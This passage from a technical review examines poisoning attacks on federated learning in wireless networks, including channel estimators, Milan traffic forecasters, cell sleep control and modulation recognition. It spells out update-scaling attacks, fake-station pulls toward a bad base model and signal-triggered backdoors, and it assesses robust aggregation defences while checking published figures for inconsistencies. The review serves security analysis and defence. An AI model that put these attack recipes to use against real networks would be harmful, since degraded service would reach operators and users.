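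The same channel estimate still called for different beams at different stations, because the simulated antennas cannot distinguish a handset in front from one behind. A single model therefore cannot choose the correct beam at every station. Isaksson and colleagues note that most real products use a different antenna layout, and that estimating the channel is a different task, so this conflict may not affect a channel estimator. The stations also had between 346 and 1,408 training examples each, which would give them weights between about 3.5% and 14% under FedAvg even without an attack.

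Isaksson and colleagues expect channels at real sites to differ more than those in their simulation, and consider tests with real data essential. Several other sources suggest why:

- **Line of sight.** *Learnware for CSI Feedback* (2026) compares 144 simulated scenes arranged around a single base station, half of them with a direct path to the station. A statistical summary of the channels distinguished the line-of-sight scenes more sharply, because it mostly reflected the direction of the direct path.
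- **Objects and materials.** *Generalizable Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback in Unseen Environments* (2025) explains that the density of objects affects how many groups of paths a channel has, while their positions and materials shape each group.
- **User positions.** *Generalizable Learning for Frequency-Domain Channel Extrapolation under Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that where users are also changes the distribution of channels, so a cell's data could change as a crowd moves through it.

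Indoor and outdoor cells are likely to differ even when they are close together. Windows can block so much of a millimetre-wave signal that an indoor station and an outdoor one may share almost no propagation paths.

Different channels do not necessarily require different models. *Generalizable Learning for Frequency-Domain Channel Extrapolation under Distribution Shift* assumes that the rule for predicting one part of the frequency band from another stays the same across environments, and that mainly the inputs change. A trained model may still have learned too little about unfamiliar inputs. *Neural CSI Compression Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a model trained to compress channel data in one simulated environment performed much worse in very different ones until it was trained further. Neighbouring cells should usually differ less than those environments did.

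An operator could measure the differences between local datasets. In *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) reduce each dataset to a few dimensions and calculate the distance between the results. For a model that compresses channel data, these distances correlated at more than 0.85 with how well a model trained on one dataset worked on another. But the operator would have to measure clean data, because false reports would also change the distances.

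Without such measurements, labels like "highly non-IID" can be hard to interpret. *EPFL-REMNet* (2025) divides locations into light, medium and heavy cases by how much the signal strengths from four base stations vary, with about a third of the locations in each. Any map would have a heavy third under this definition, even if the differences were small.

### Grouping similar stations

If one model does not suit every station, an operator can train several. Isaksson and colleagues build on a method called the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which forms groups during training:

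1. The aggregator sends several shared models to each station.
2. Each station tests them on its own data and chooses the one with the lowest loss.
3. The station trains that model and returns the new parameters.
4. The aggregator averages the parameters separately for each model.

On the simulated street, IFCA chose the correct beam 62.9% of the time. The best variant reached 67.7% by starting with groups of stations whose signals came from similar directions and choosing models at random, with better models more likely to be chosen. It also needed a third less data to send models to the stations. Grouping by signal direction alone did not help, because the stations differed mainly in which beam was correct. An operator therefore needs to know how its stations differ.

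*Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation* (2025) applies grouping to channel estimation in networks with reflecting surfaces that can redirect signals.

Isaksson and colleagues did not include attackers, and grouping could make some attacks easier. If the operator divides ten stations into two groups of five, the median can tolerate only two hostile stations in each group, so three in the same group can take control of its model. An attacker who relies on handsets would also need fewer of them. In the earlier example, making most of the data false at three stations takes about 231 of the 1,000 handsets, compared with just over 375 for six stations.

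The damage would then reach five stations instead of ten. Grouping might even isolate the false data, because stations with similar false data could all choose one model and leave the honest stations with another. But an attacker who controls a station can lie about which model suits it best and join whichever group it wants to harm. An operator could prevent this by assigning groups from facts it already knows, such as whether a station is indoors, instead of letting stations choose.

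### Keeping part of the model local

Another approach is to share only some layers of the neural network and let each station train the others itself. In a test on handwritten digits, *Lightweight Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing with Statistical and Device Heterogeneity* (2025) found that the best proportion of layers to keep local increased as clients' data differed more.

Local layers could help clean stations adapt when another station has poisoned the shared layers. They protect the attacked station less, because its local layers train only on its own data and no other station's contribution dilutes the false examples. The small network that Fang and colleagues used is also hard to divide into shared and local layers. Keeping only the last layer local would change little, because it has only about 4% of the parameters. The last two layers together have 89%, so keeping both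 local would leave each station to train most of the network on about 200 examples.

### Learning how much weight each station deserves

An aggregator could also keep a single model but adjust the stations' weights during training. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that removing suspicious clients can leave some kinds of data under-represented, and that equal weights for the remaining clients do not correct this. Their method chooses the weights that give the lowest combined loss after the next update. It limits each client's weight and the number of clients with nonzero weight.

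In tests on images, this defence worked better than existing ones, especially when clients' data differed greatly and many clients were hostile. It may suit radio networks less well, because minimising the combined loss favours clients with low losses. A station surrounded by moving traffic and reflective buildings could have a high loss, and might therefore lose influence, simply because its channels are hard to estimate.

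The trusted dataset that Xiao and colleagues keep at the aggregator has a similar weakness if its measurements all come from one kind of place. Outdoor measurements alone, for example, would pull an honest indoor station's update in the wrong direction, so the operator would need measurements from each kind of cell.

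## Can a hostile base station defeat robust aggregation?

An attacker who controls a base station can send the aggregator any parameters, which is a much harder test of rules such as the median and Krum than false data from handsets. Researchers have documented these attacks best in traffic forecasting. The attacker succeeds in most published experiments. However, one of the two main attacks succeeds largely because the aggregator receives parameters from only a few stations at a time, and the results for the other are difficult to reconcile with how a median works.

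### The forecasting task and the Milan data

A forecaster predicts a cell's traffic in the next time step from the volumes in the last few steps and, because demand follows a daily pattern, at the same time on previous days. Each station trains on its own records, usually with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences. The aggregator then combines the stations' parameters as it would for a channel estimator.

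Most of the experiments use records that Telecom Italia released for Milan. The records cover text messages, calls and internet use from 1 November 2013 to 1 January 2014, according to *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Ma, Yang and Jiao, 2025). The data divide the city into 10,000 squares. Zheng and Li, and separately Zhang, Fang and colleagues, pick 100 squares at random and treat each one as a base station. The traffic is real, though more than a decade old, but the network is simulated, and real stations do not serve neat squares.

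### Reversing the last update

In Zheng and Li's attack, a hostile station builds its update in three steps:

1. It starts from the shared model of the previous round, which undoes whatever the last round achieved.
2. It trains on its own traffic records in the wrong direction, so that the MSE goes up. It uses a tenth of the normal step size, because larger steps can make the parameters explode.
3. It subtracts the current shared model from the result, multiplies the difference by a large factor, usually 1,000, and sends that as its update.

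Suppose the last round raised a parameter from 0.90 to 0.95. The hostile station resets it to 0.90, a change of −0.05 from the current value, and training in the wrong direction might extend that change to −0.06. The station then multiplies the change by 1,000 and sends −60. If it is one of ten stations, plain averaging moves the parameter by about −6. In the next round, a hostile station starts by reversing this much larger change and multiplies it again, so the damage can grow from round to round.

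The second step also disguises the attack. Without it, every hostile update would be an exact negative multiple of the last shared change, which the aggregator could easily detect.

Zheng and Li made 20 of the 100 stations hostile and ran 100 rounds. They repeated the experiment on records from Trentino, a mostly rural province. The table gives the MSE on the last seven days of data, which the stations did not train on. The last two columns give results for an attacker that shrinks its updates to pass a size check.

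| Records | No attack | FedAvg | Median | Size check only | Size check and Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.37 | 1.6 billion | 2.4 million | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Milan, calls | 0.08 | 2.7 billion | 3.2 million | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Milan, internet | 0.11 | 35 million | 3.8 million | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trentino, texts | 2.23 | 3.0 billion | 390,000 | 3.14 | 4.25 |
| Trentino, calls | 1.60 | 5.4 billion | 87,000 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
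| Trentino, internet | 4.80 | 3.0 billion | 270,000 | 4.56 | 5.20 |

With FedAvg, the attack multiplied the error by more than 10<sup>8</sup>. The paper's summary gives a range of damage from "over 50%" to 10<sup>8</sup> times, but the lower figure comes from a different attack, data poisoning in a system where one server collects everyone's records.

In that attack, each hostile station changes its own records by up to 20% of their range. It trains trial models to find the changes that would do the most harm. In each trial step it applies only about a fifth of its changes, so that the trial models learn from mostly clean data, as the server's model will. The attack raised the error by more than 50% in ten of twelve tests, and by 28% and 44% in the other two.

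Zheng and Li's defence against data poisoning removes the examples in which traffic jumps most from one time step to the next. On Milan's internet records, the attack raised the LSTM's error from 0.11 to 0.37, and the filter lowered it to 0.14. But on Trentino's call records, the filter raised the error from 1.14 to 1.54. Like the loss filter for channel estimators, this filter can discard genuine changes, such as the surge in traffic when a concert ends.

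### Why the median failed

A median over all 100 stations should withstand the 20 hostile ones. But the aggregator in this experiment picks ten stations at random in each round, so the number of hostile stations among them varies.

On average, two of the ten are hostile. The chance that five or more are hostile is about 2.5% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 92%. When five hostile values fall on the same side of the honest ones, the median is the average of one honest value and one hostile value. That hostile value may be a thousand times too large, so one round like this can wreck the model. Zheng and Li give the same explanation.

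The trimmed mean is even more vulnerable because it removed only two values from each end, and nearly a third of rounds contain three or more hostile stations.

These results show a weakness in the sampling more than in the aggregation rules. An aggregator that collected updates from all 100 stations in every round would never face a hostile majority. That is difficult with millions of phones, but it should be feasible with 100 base stations on fixed links. If an operator has to sample, it needs to configure the rule for the worst round it is likely to draw rather than the average one.

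### Checking the size of each update

Zheng and Li's own defence uses the fact that a very harmful update also has to be very large. In each round, the aggregator measures the length of every update (the square root of the sum of its squared values). It then calculates the median length *μ* and the median deviation from it, *σ*. The round fails the check if the longest update exceeds either 40*μ* or *μ* + 400*σ*.

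Honest updates vary in length, so Zheng and Li set these limits loosely enough that training without attackers would always pass. A hostile station can also pass by shrinking its update to at most about ten times the length of the last shared change.

The check still prevents most of the damage. On Milan's internet records, the error under attack was 0.16 with the check and 35 million without it. Adding Multi-Krum reduced the error to 0.12, close to the 0.11 without an attack. Multi-Krum rejects the hostile updates in most rounds, and the check limits the damage in the others.

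Zheng and Li put the remaining damage at about 20% on average when the aggregator uses both defences, but the results varied widely. Combining the check with a trimmed mean left almost no damage for Trentino's calls, while the error for Trentino's text messages nearly doubled when the check was combined with the median or Multi-Krum. The check alone did better on those text messages, which suggests that the robust rules were discarding useful honest updates. As with channel data, these rules work less well when stations differ.

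### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Zhang, Fang and colleagues take a different approach, which they call fake traffic injection. The fake stations send false parameters that pull the shared model towards a base model, a fixed set of parameters that forecasts badly, such as an untrained network. Despite the attack's name, the stations do not need to invent any traffic.

Cao and Gong (2022) proposed this idea in *MPAF* as an attack for fake clients with no data of their own. They argue that it is strong because it pulls towards the same fixed point in every round, so its effects add up, while random noise and reversed updates push in different directions in different rounds and partly cancel out. *Fake or Compromised* (2024) describes MPAF as the simplest attack of its kind and places it at one end of a range of attacks ordered by impact and cost.

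Let **w**<sup>t</sup> be the current shared model, **b** the base model and *λ* a scaling factor. Each fake station in Zhang, Fang and colleagues' attack sends

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{fake}} = \lambda\mathbf{b} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{w}^t = \mathbf{w}^t + \lambda(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{w}^t).$$

The fake station sends the base model if *λ* is 1, and a point ten times as far away in the same direction if *λ* is 10.

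Suppose a fifth of the stations are fake, *λ* is 10, and the honest stations send something close to the current model because training has nearly finished. Plain averaging then gives

$$\mathbf{w}^{t+1} \approx 0.8\,\mathbf{w}^t + 0.2\left[\mathbf{w}^t + 10(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{w}^t)\right] = \mathbf{w}^t + 2(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{w}^t).$$

The shared model moves twice its distance to the base model, so it ends up equally far away on the other side. For example, if a parameter is 1 in the shared model and 0 in the base model, the fake stations send −9 and the average is −1.

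The published algorithm also adjusts *λ* before sending the fake model. It raises *λ* whenever the fake model has moved further from the shared model, and lowers it otherwise. But this distance is *λ* times the distance between the shared model and the base model, so raising *λ* always increases it. Starting from 10, the search always ends close to 20, whatever the data or the defence. With *λ* at 20, plain averaging moves the shared model by four times its distance to the base model. It lands past the base model, three times as far away as before, and the distance triples again every round unless honest training pulls it back.

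Zhang, Fang and colleagues say the aggregator cannot distinguish these updates from honest ones, and they criticise MPAF for using factors so large that a server would notice. But their own search does not limit how conspicuous an update is. If the base model is the untrained network, a fake update is at least ten times as long as the distance the model has moved since training began. An honest update late in training is usually a small fraction of that distance. Zheng and Li's size check would probably detect the difference, but the test did not include it.

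### What the tests reported

The tests used 100 stations, a fake share of 20% and Milan's internet records. The figures are mean absolute errors, the average size of the forecasting error. Zhang, Fang and colleagues cap all errors at 100, so an entry of 100 in the table may represent a larger error.

FLTrust, one of the rules in the table, requires the aggregator to have some trustworthy data. The aggregator trains on this data, compares the direction of its own update with that of each station's update, and gives more weight to stations whose updates point the same way. GLID is the defence that the same paper proposes.

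| Rule | No attack | Zheng and Li's attack | MPAF, factor 1,000 | Fake traffic injection, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.211 | 0.698 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.211 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.239 | 0.212 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 | 100 |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 3.182 | 100 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 72.4 |

Taken at face value, fake traffic injection defeats every rule. The result for the mean is what the formula predicts. The others are surprising.

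Krum should have resisted the attack. With 100 stations and an allowance for 20 hostile ones, it scores each station's update by its distance from the 78 nearest other updates. A fake update matches only 19 others, so at least 59 of its 78 neighbours are distant honest updates. An honest update has 79 other honest updates near it, so its score should be far lower.

The FLTrust result is also puzzling. The version published in 2021 ignores updates that point away from the server's own update and rescales the rest to the same length as the server's, so multiplying an update by 10 or 1,000 should make no difference. Zhang, Fang and colleagues describe how FLTrust weights updates but don't mention the rescaling. If they left it out, their test is weak evidence about the original.

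Zheng and Li's attack was also much weaker here than in their own paper. It roughly tripled the error under plain averaging, whereas they reported an increase by a factor of more than 10<sup>8</sup> with the same scaling factor.

### Could the median really have collapsed?

If 20% of the values for a parameter are false and lie above all the honest stations' values, the median of the whole set is the 62.5th percentile of the honest values. If the false values lie below, the median is the 37.5th percentile. Either way, the median stays within the honest range, and making the false values more extreme doesn't change it.

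The table shows how far the median can move in one round, assuming honest values follow a bell curve. The last column gives the error that Zhang, Fang and colleagues report for the median under their attack.

| Fake share | Honest percentile that the median picks | Shift, in honest standard deviations | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6th | 0.07 | 0.229 |
| 10% | 55.6th | 0.14 | 0.258 |
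| 20% | 62.5th | 0.32 | 100 or more |
| 30% | 71.4th | 0.57 | 100 or more |
| 40% | 83.3rd | 0.97 | 100 or more |

Between 10% and 20%, the possible shift per round slightly more than doubles, while the reported error rises at least 390 times.

Small shifts can add up over many rounds, as Cao and Gong argue. If the fake stations push a parameter by *s* every round and honest training then removes a share *ρ* of the accumulated displacement, the displacement settles at about *s*/*ρ*. With a fake share of 20%, that is 3.2 honest standard deviations if training removes a tenth of the displacement per round, and 32 if it removes a hundredth. Drift can therefore do real damage when local training is slow. In one of Cao and Gong's tests, a 10% share of fake clients cut a classifier's accuracy by 32%, even though the aggregator used a trimmed mean and was given the number of fake clients.

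But drift cannot easily explain an error more than 470 times the normal one. The fake stations always pull towards the base model, which in this attack is their initial model, so the pull reverses once a parameter passes its value in the base model. Under a median, the parameter cannot move far past that value, because each round's result stays among the honest values. The worst likely outcome is a forecaster about as bad as the base model, so the error should resemble that of an untrained network.

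The comparison with MPAF is even harder to explain. In Cao and Gong's paper, MPAF sends an update of *λ*(**b** − **w**<sup>t</sup>), which is algebraically the same as fake traffic injection, so the two attacks in the test should differ only in the factor. According to Zhang, Fang and colleagues, the median's error under fake traffic injection was 0.501 with a starting factor of 1 and at least 100 with a factor of 10. Under MPAF with a factor of 1,000, it was 0.211, the same as without an attack. A median should not behave like this, since moving the false values further out can never bring the result back towards the correct one.

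The versions may differ in ways the formulas do not show. Zhang, Fang and colleagues describe MPAF once as a pull based on the initial model and once as a reversal of the last shared update. If they tested the reversal, the malicious updates could have cancelled out over the rounds. That would explain why MPAF did no harm, but not why the other attack did so much harm.

Random sampling of stations seems unlikely to explain the sudden jump between fake shares of 10% and 20%, because the paper describes every station as taking part in every round, and sampling would have let MPAF through as well. Sampling would otherwise fit the jump. If the aggregator sampled ten stations per round, the chance of at least five fake stations in some round out of 100 would be about 7% with a fake share of 10%, and 92% with 20%.

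Some of the reported numbers also contradict one another. For any set of errors, the MSE is at least the square of the mean absolute error. GLID's mean absolute error of 72.4 therefore requires an MSE of at least 5,200, but the paper gives 27.5. For FLTrust under Zheng and Li's attack, the mean absolute error of 3.182 requires an MSE above 10, but the paper gives 1.208. The two figures in each pair cannot both come from the same forecasts on the same scale. The figures in Zheng and Li's paper are consistent with this bound.

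Two later papers report the same collapse, but neither is an independent replication. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version of the original study and applies the attack to digital twins, virtual copies of a network that operators can use for forecasts and planning. In its first results table, every mean absolute error below the cap in both papers is exactly 0.070 higher than in the original, whatever the rule or attack. Separate training runs would not normally differ by the same amount to three decimal places. *Digital Network Twins for Next-Generation Wireless*, an overview by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), repeats figures from the extended version and renames the attack and the defence.

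No outside team appears to have reproduced the collapse. A simple check would resolve much of the doubt. With 20% fake stations, a true median always keeps each combined parameter between the smallest and largest honest values, so researchers could record whether this holds in every round. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that an attacker with a fifth of the stations can break a median.

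### Does GLID work?

GLID (global-local inconsistency detection) is meant to remove a variable number of suspicious values instead of a fixed share. For each parameter, the aggregator calculates the mean and standard deviation over all stations and discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then averages the remaining values, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the mean.

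Under fake traffic injection, GLID's error was 72.4, about 340 times the 0.211 without an attack, and no operator could use such a forecast. Zhang, Fang and colleagues call this performance stable because the error stayed below 100. GLID's advantage over the other rules also can't be measured, because their reported errors are capped.

The design has a basic weakness against fake stations that all send the same value. Extreme values increase the standard deviation, which widens the range that GLID accepts. If a share *f* of the stations sends one distant value and the honest stations are close together, the distance of the false value from the mean, in standard deviations, is

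$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

For a fake share of 20%, this is exactly 2, however extreme the value, so GLID's limit of 3 never removes it. The limit can catch such a group only if the group makes up less than 10% of the stations.

The weighting still helps by reducing the fake stations' combined influence from 20% to about 6%. But with a scaling factor of 10, that influence is enough to move the shared model 59% of the way to the base model in one round. A median would keep the shared model within the range of the honest values. By the same arithmetic, MPAF with a factor of 1,000 should have severely damaged GLID, yet the paper reports no damage, so the tested program may not match the published description.

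Zhang, Fang and colleagues also tried other ways to set the limits. One uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The fake stations, at 20%, are too few to reach either percentile, so this version should have excluded them completely, but its reported error was at least 100. Fixed limits at the 20th and 80th percentiles, which should also have removed them, gave an error of 72.2.

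The extended version describes choosing limits as a compromise between keeping honest stations with unusual traffic and excluding the attacker. This is harder with traffic than with channel estimation because demand can differ greatly between neighbouring cells.

### A defence that does not wait for every station

Ma and colleagues propose a defence for asynchronous training, in which the aggregator updates the shared model as soon as some of the stations have replied, so that one slow station does not delay the others. Their method also adds random noise to each station's training data to protect privacy, and trains the model to cope with the uncertainty the noise creates.

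The method resists hostile stations by penalizing the absolute difference between each station's parameters and the shared ones. When the aggregator adjusts a shared parameter to reduce this penalty, the effect of each station's value depends only on whether it is higher or lower than the shared one. A station that sends −9 and one that sends −9 million therefore push the parameter down by the same amount. A median limits the effect of extreme values for much the same reason, since it minimizes the total absolute distance to the other values.

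Ma and colleagues measured the root mean square error, the square root of the MSE, in tests on Milan's records. These errors are on a different scale from the other studies' figures, so only the changes in error are comparable.

| Forecast | No hostile clients | 10% hostile | 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next hour | 55.7 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Next day | 88.0 | 96.0 | 105.2 |

With 30% hostile clients, the error rose by 6% for next-hour predictions and by 20% for next-day predictions. With 10% hostile clients, the method also did better than two earlier defences that use similar penalties, although their next-hour errors were only 3% to 4% higher.

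These losses are much smaller than in the other studies, but the attack may have been weaker too. The paper defines hostile clients as cooperating and sending arbitrary messages, but doesn't name the attack used in its tests. The tests include neither fake traffic injection nor Zheng and Li's attack.

Ma and colleagues also ran a test with up to 80% hostile clients and report that training slows because fewer clients take part. Training would also slow if the hostile stations stayed silent, so the test provides little evidence about resistance to false parameters.

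Asynchronous training may also allow an attack that the tests do not cover. A hostile station does not have to train, so it can reply before the honest ones. If 20 of 100 stations are hostile and the aggregator updates the model after the first 30 replies, two-thirds of those replies could be false. The limit on how far each station can move the model would slow the damage, but the attacker would have a majority in every round without relying on chance, as Zheng and Li's attack does. An operator could prevent this by capping how often each station may contribute, or by waiting for a minimum share of all stations to reply before each update.

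## What harm follows when the poisoned model controls the network?

A bad traffic forecast does damage only when the network acts on it. The clearest evidence of the harm comes from simulations in which a shared model decides when base stations switch off. With three of 20 stations compromised, the worst attack cut the data the network delivered by more than two-thirds. There is much less evidence of harm for channel estimation, because researchers have measured errors in the estimates but not their effect on users' connections.

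### How the stations learn when to sleep

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues simulate one macro station and 20 small stations, each serving 3 to 11 handsets, over a typical day of residential traffic. A small station can be active, asleep or in deep sleep. Sleep uses 50% of the energy of active mode and deep sleep uses 15%, but a station takes longer to wake from deep sleep. The macro station stays on and takes over the traffic of any sleeping small station.

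The stations use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. After each decision, a station receives the reward

$$r = 0.25\,b - \epsilon - 0.05\,P,$$

where *b* is its throughput (the data it delivers per second), *ϵ* its packet loss rate and *P* its energy use. A neural network estimates the long-term reward of each mode from recent traffic at the small station and the macro station. These estimates are called Q-values, and the station normally picks the mode with the highest one. Training then moves the Q-value of the chosen mode towards

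$$r + 0.8 \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus 80% of the best Q-value in the next situation, *s*′. The macro station averages the 20 neural networks and sends the result back.

### Three ways to teach bad decisions

The attacker has compromised the control software at a few small stations. In the simplest attack, it selects high-reward records, about 5% of those stored at each compromised station, and makes their rewards negative. If staying active in a busy hour earned a reward of 3, the record now contains −3, so the station learns to avoid a good decision.

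A stealthier attack generates parameters that resemble honest ones. The compromised stations behave normally at first and collect a copy of the shared model in each round. They then train a generative adversarial network on these copies. It generates only the output layer, about 100 of roughly 3,300 parameters by the stated layer sizes, because the stations have too few samples to imitate the whole model. The attacker then feeds the generator a different kind of random noise than it was trained on. The resulting parameters have a similar distribution to honest ones but don't encode sensible decisions.

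The third attack trains the model to make bad decisions while keeping it close to the shared model. The compromised station minimises

$$\left(r + 0.8\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + Q(s,a)\right)^2 + \omega\left\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_g\right\|^2.$$

Normal training has a minus sign before *Q*(*s*, *a*). The plus sign pushes each Q-value towards the negative of its proper value. If the proper values are 5 for active, 2 for sleep and 1 for deep sleep, they become −5, −2 and −1, and the station goes into deep sleep when it should stay on. The last term is a regularisation penalty that grows as the station's parameters **w** move away from the shared parameters **w**<sub>g</sub>, which makes the update harder to distinguish from an honest one.

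### How much service the network lost

The table shows the losses when three of the 20 stations are compromised. Energy efficiency is the data delivered per unit of energy, so if the two reported losses come from the same runs, they also imply a change in energy use.

| Attack | Throughput | Energy efficiency | Implied energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards | −10.2% | −3.9% | −7% |
| Generated parameters | −36.5% | −28.7% | −11% |
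| Bad decisions close to the shared model | −69.3% | −79.5% | +50% |

According to the paper's summary, its two new attacks degrade performance by 34% and 77%. Neither number appears in the detailed results, but the 34% must refer to the attack that uses generated parameters and the 77% to the regularisation attack. The simple averages of each attack's two losses are 32.6% and 74.4%.

The implied energy use suggests that the first two attacks made stations sleep too much. Under the third, the network used more energy to deliver less data, as it would if stations slept when busy and stayed awake when idle.

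Sleeping stations can reduce throughput this much because the macro station cannot replace them all. Peak traffic across the small stations totals 240 to 360 megabits per second. To carry all of it in the 20 MHz of spectrum that the paper lists, the macro station would need to deliver 12 to 18 bits per second per hertz, far more than a typical link to a handset can carry. Handsets would still have coverage, so users would mostly notice slow service and lost packets.

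Three average stations carry about 15% of the small stations' traffic, so the two larger losses must have affected honest stations too. The 10.2% loss from reversed rewards could in principle come from the compromised stations alone. The paper reports only network-wide averages, which do not show whether that attack also affected honest stations.

In the same team's earlier simulation, one of eight small stations was malicious. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* that false rewards reduced energy efficiency by 18% at the heaviest traffic load, although the false records made up only 0.6% of all stations' data. In the later simulation, they made up a similar share, about 0.75%, but energy efficiency fell by just 3.9%. The earlier network carried much more traffic per station, so the harm seems to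 depend heavily on how busy the network is.

The 2023 paper also tested a backdoor that sends a station into deep sleep when its traffic is very high. An attacker can trigger it by connecting a handset that demands a lot of data. At the heaviest load, the backdoor reduced energy efficiency by 52%. Ordinary traffic at that load may have triggered it too, which would make it more damaging but also easier to notice.

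### Detecting bad models, or checking them locally

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' first defence runs at the macro station and uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The macro station selects a few models that seem reliable because they resemble the others, and trains the autoencoder on their parameters. It then uses the autoencoder to reconstruct every station's parameters. Unfamiliar parameters should be harder to reconstruct, so the macro station excludes any model with an above-average reconstruction error.

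Unless all the models have equal errors, at least one has an above-average error, so this rule discards stations even when nobody attacks. With non-IID data, the discarded stations are likely to be honest ones with unusual traffic.

The other defence uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs instead of copying its parameters. Each small station keeps a local model, which makes its decisions, and a separate copy of the shared model. In each round:

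1. The station runs both models on its own recent data and converts their Q-values into probabilities for the three modes.
2. It measures how far the probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
3. If the divergence is above a threshold Θ, the local model trains only on the station's own data, and the shared copy learns from the local model.
4. If the divergence is below Θ, the local model also learns from the shared copy.
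5. The station sends the shared copy to the macro station for averaging.

A poisoned shared model therefore never overwrites the model that controls the station.

Both defences worked against reversed rewards, even with five stations compromised. The autoencoder restored almost all of the lost performance, and distillation restored throughput and energy efficiency to at least 95% of their normal levels. Against the other two attacks, with three stations compromised, distillation did much better:

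- **Generated parameters.** Distillation restored throughput to 95.3% of its normal level and energy efficiency to 95.7%. The autoencoder raised them by 29.9% and 9.4%, which would leave them at about 82% and 78% of normal if these are relative increases.
- **Bad decisions close to the shared model.** Distillation restored almost all of the throughput and at least 94.2% of the energy efficiency. The autoencoder reached 81.2% and 82.3%.

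The paper also compares both defences with Krum, which barely helped against generated parameters and restored at most about three-quarters of normal performance against the regularisation attack. But the published formulas describe a weaker rule than Krum. This rule compares only how far each station's parameters have moved from the shared model, so it treats two updates of equal length as identical even if they point in opposite directions. The results therefore do not show that either defence is better than the real Krum.

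The autoencoder defence uses the same comparison to choose its reliable models. A hostile station's model could be chosen if its update has a typical length, and the autoencoder would then learn to treat that model's parameters as normal. This may explain why the defence was weaker against the stealthier attacks.

### Is there a limit to the number of wrong decisions?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues claim that the local check limits the damage from any poisoning attack. Changing a station's preferred mode in a given situation requires some minimum divergence between the two models. If *E* is the average of this minimum over the station's data, they put the upper bound on the probability of a wrong decision at

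$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\Theta}{E}.$$

The idea is that the threshold gives the attacker a fixed budget of divergence, and each wrong decision uses up part of it.

However, the published formula for *E* leaves out a factor. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, it gives a minimum divergence of 1.12, but the true value is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.02, the claimed limit would be 1.8% instead of 20%. Adding 1 to all three Q-values shows the error, because the probabilities stay the same but the published minimum increases by a factor of about 2.7. The proof also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the algorithm.

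Even with a corrected formula, an average does not give a true upper limit. Suppose the amount needed to change a decision is 0.01 in half of all situations and 0.19 in the other half, for an average of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.005, the claimed limit is 5%, but an attacker who targets only the situations that need 0.01 could change half of all decisions. In those situations the local model would rate two modes almost equally, so each mistake might do little harm.

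The most important problem is the proof's assumption that, without an attack, a station's own data are always enough to train its local model to choose the best action. If that is true, the station could ignore the shared model and avoid poisoning. Federated learning could still help it learn faster, but would not improve its final decisions.

The same paper justifies federated learning by saying that stations have limited local data. The 2023 paper's results also conflict with the assumption, since stations that trained together earned much higher rewards than stations that trained alone. The limit might still apply late in training, once each station has gathered enough experience. It would do little to protect a new station, which has the most to gain from the shared model and no good local model to check it against.

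Like the loss filter for channel estimators, the check could reject useful but unfamiliar knowledge. The defence tests do not include stations that train alone, so it is unclear how much of the 95% recovery the stations could have achieved without sharing.

### Misidentifying radio signals

Researchers have also poisoned models that recognise modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data by varying a wave's amplitude, phase or frequency. Cognitive radios, which look for unused spectrum and adapt to the signals around them, can use these models to identify unfamiliar transmissions.

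Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Attacking Modulation Recognition with Adversarial Federated Learning in Cognitive Radio-Enabled IoT*, describe a backdoor triggered by a chaotic signal, which looks like noise but follows a fixed rule, so the attacker can reproduce it. Hostile participants add the signal to their training examples and attach false labels. The shared model works normally until the attacker transmits the same signal.

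The tests used RadioML, a public collection of software-generated signals with ten types of modulation. When 25% of participants were hostile, the attack reduced the shared model's accuracy by about 20%, compared with about 80% for a single local model. It had little effect on four types, including QPSK, which encodes data only in the phase. It affected three others most, including QAM16 and QAM64, which also use amplitude.

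*How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) describes another attack, which does not require the attacker to transmit anything after training. Compromised devices add small disturbances to their training signals, in the direction that most increases the model's error. With three of ten devices compromised, accuracy fell by more than 31% when all devices had similar data and by more than 17% when each had only three types of signal. Differences between devices limited the damage here because an attacker could corrupt only the types it held. The aggregator used plain averaging, so there was no defence for these differences to weaken.

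In *Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks*, Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that learns how much weight to give each participant. They report that it outperforms existing methods both with and without poisoning.

The two attack studies measure recognition accuracy but not the effect on communication. The effect on ordinary mobile service would probably be small, because a base station normally signals to its handsets which modulation to use. A cognitive radio that relied on the poisoned model could misidentify who is transmitting or fail to decode a signal.

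### From a wrong channel estimate to a slower connection

No published study appears to measure how a poisoned federated channel estimator affects data rates or dropped connections. Fang and colleagues report only the mean squared error, which is not enough to predict the harm.

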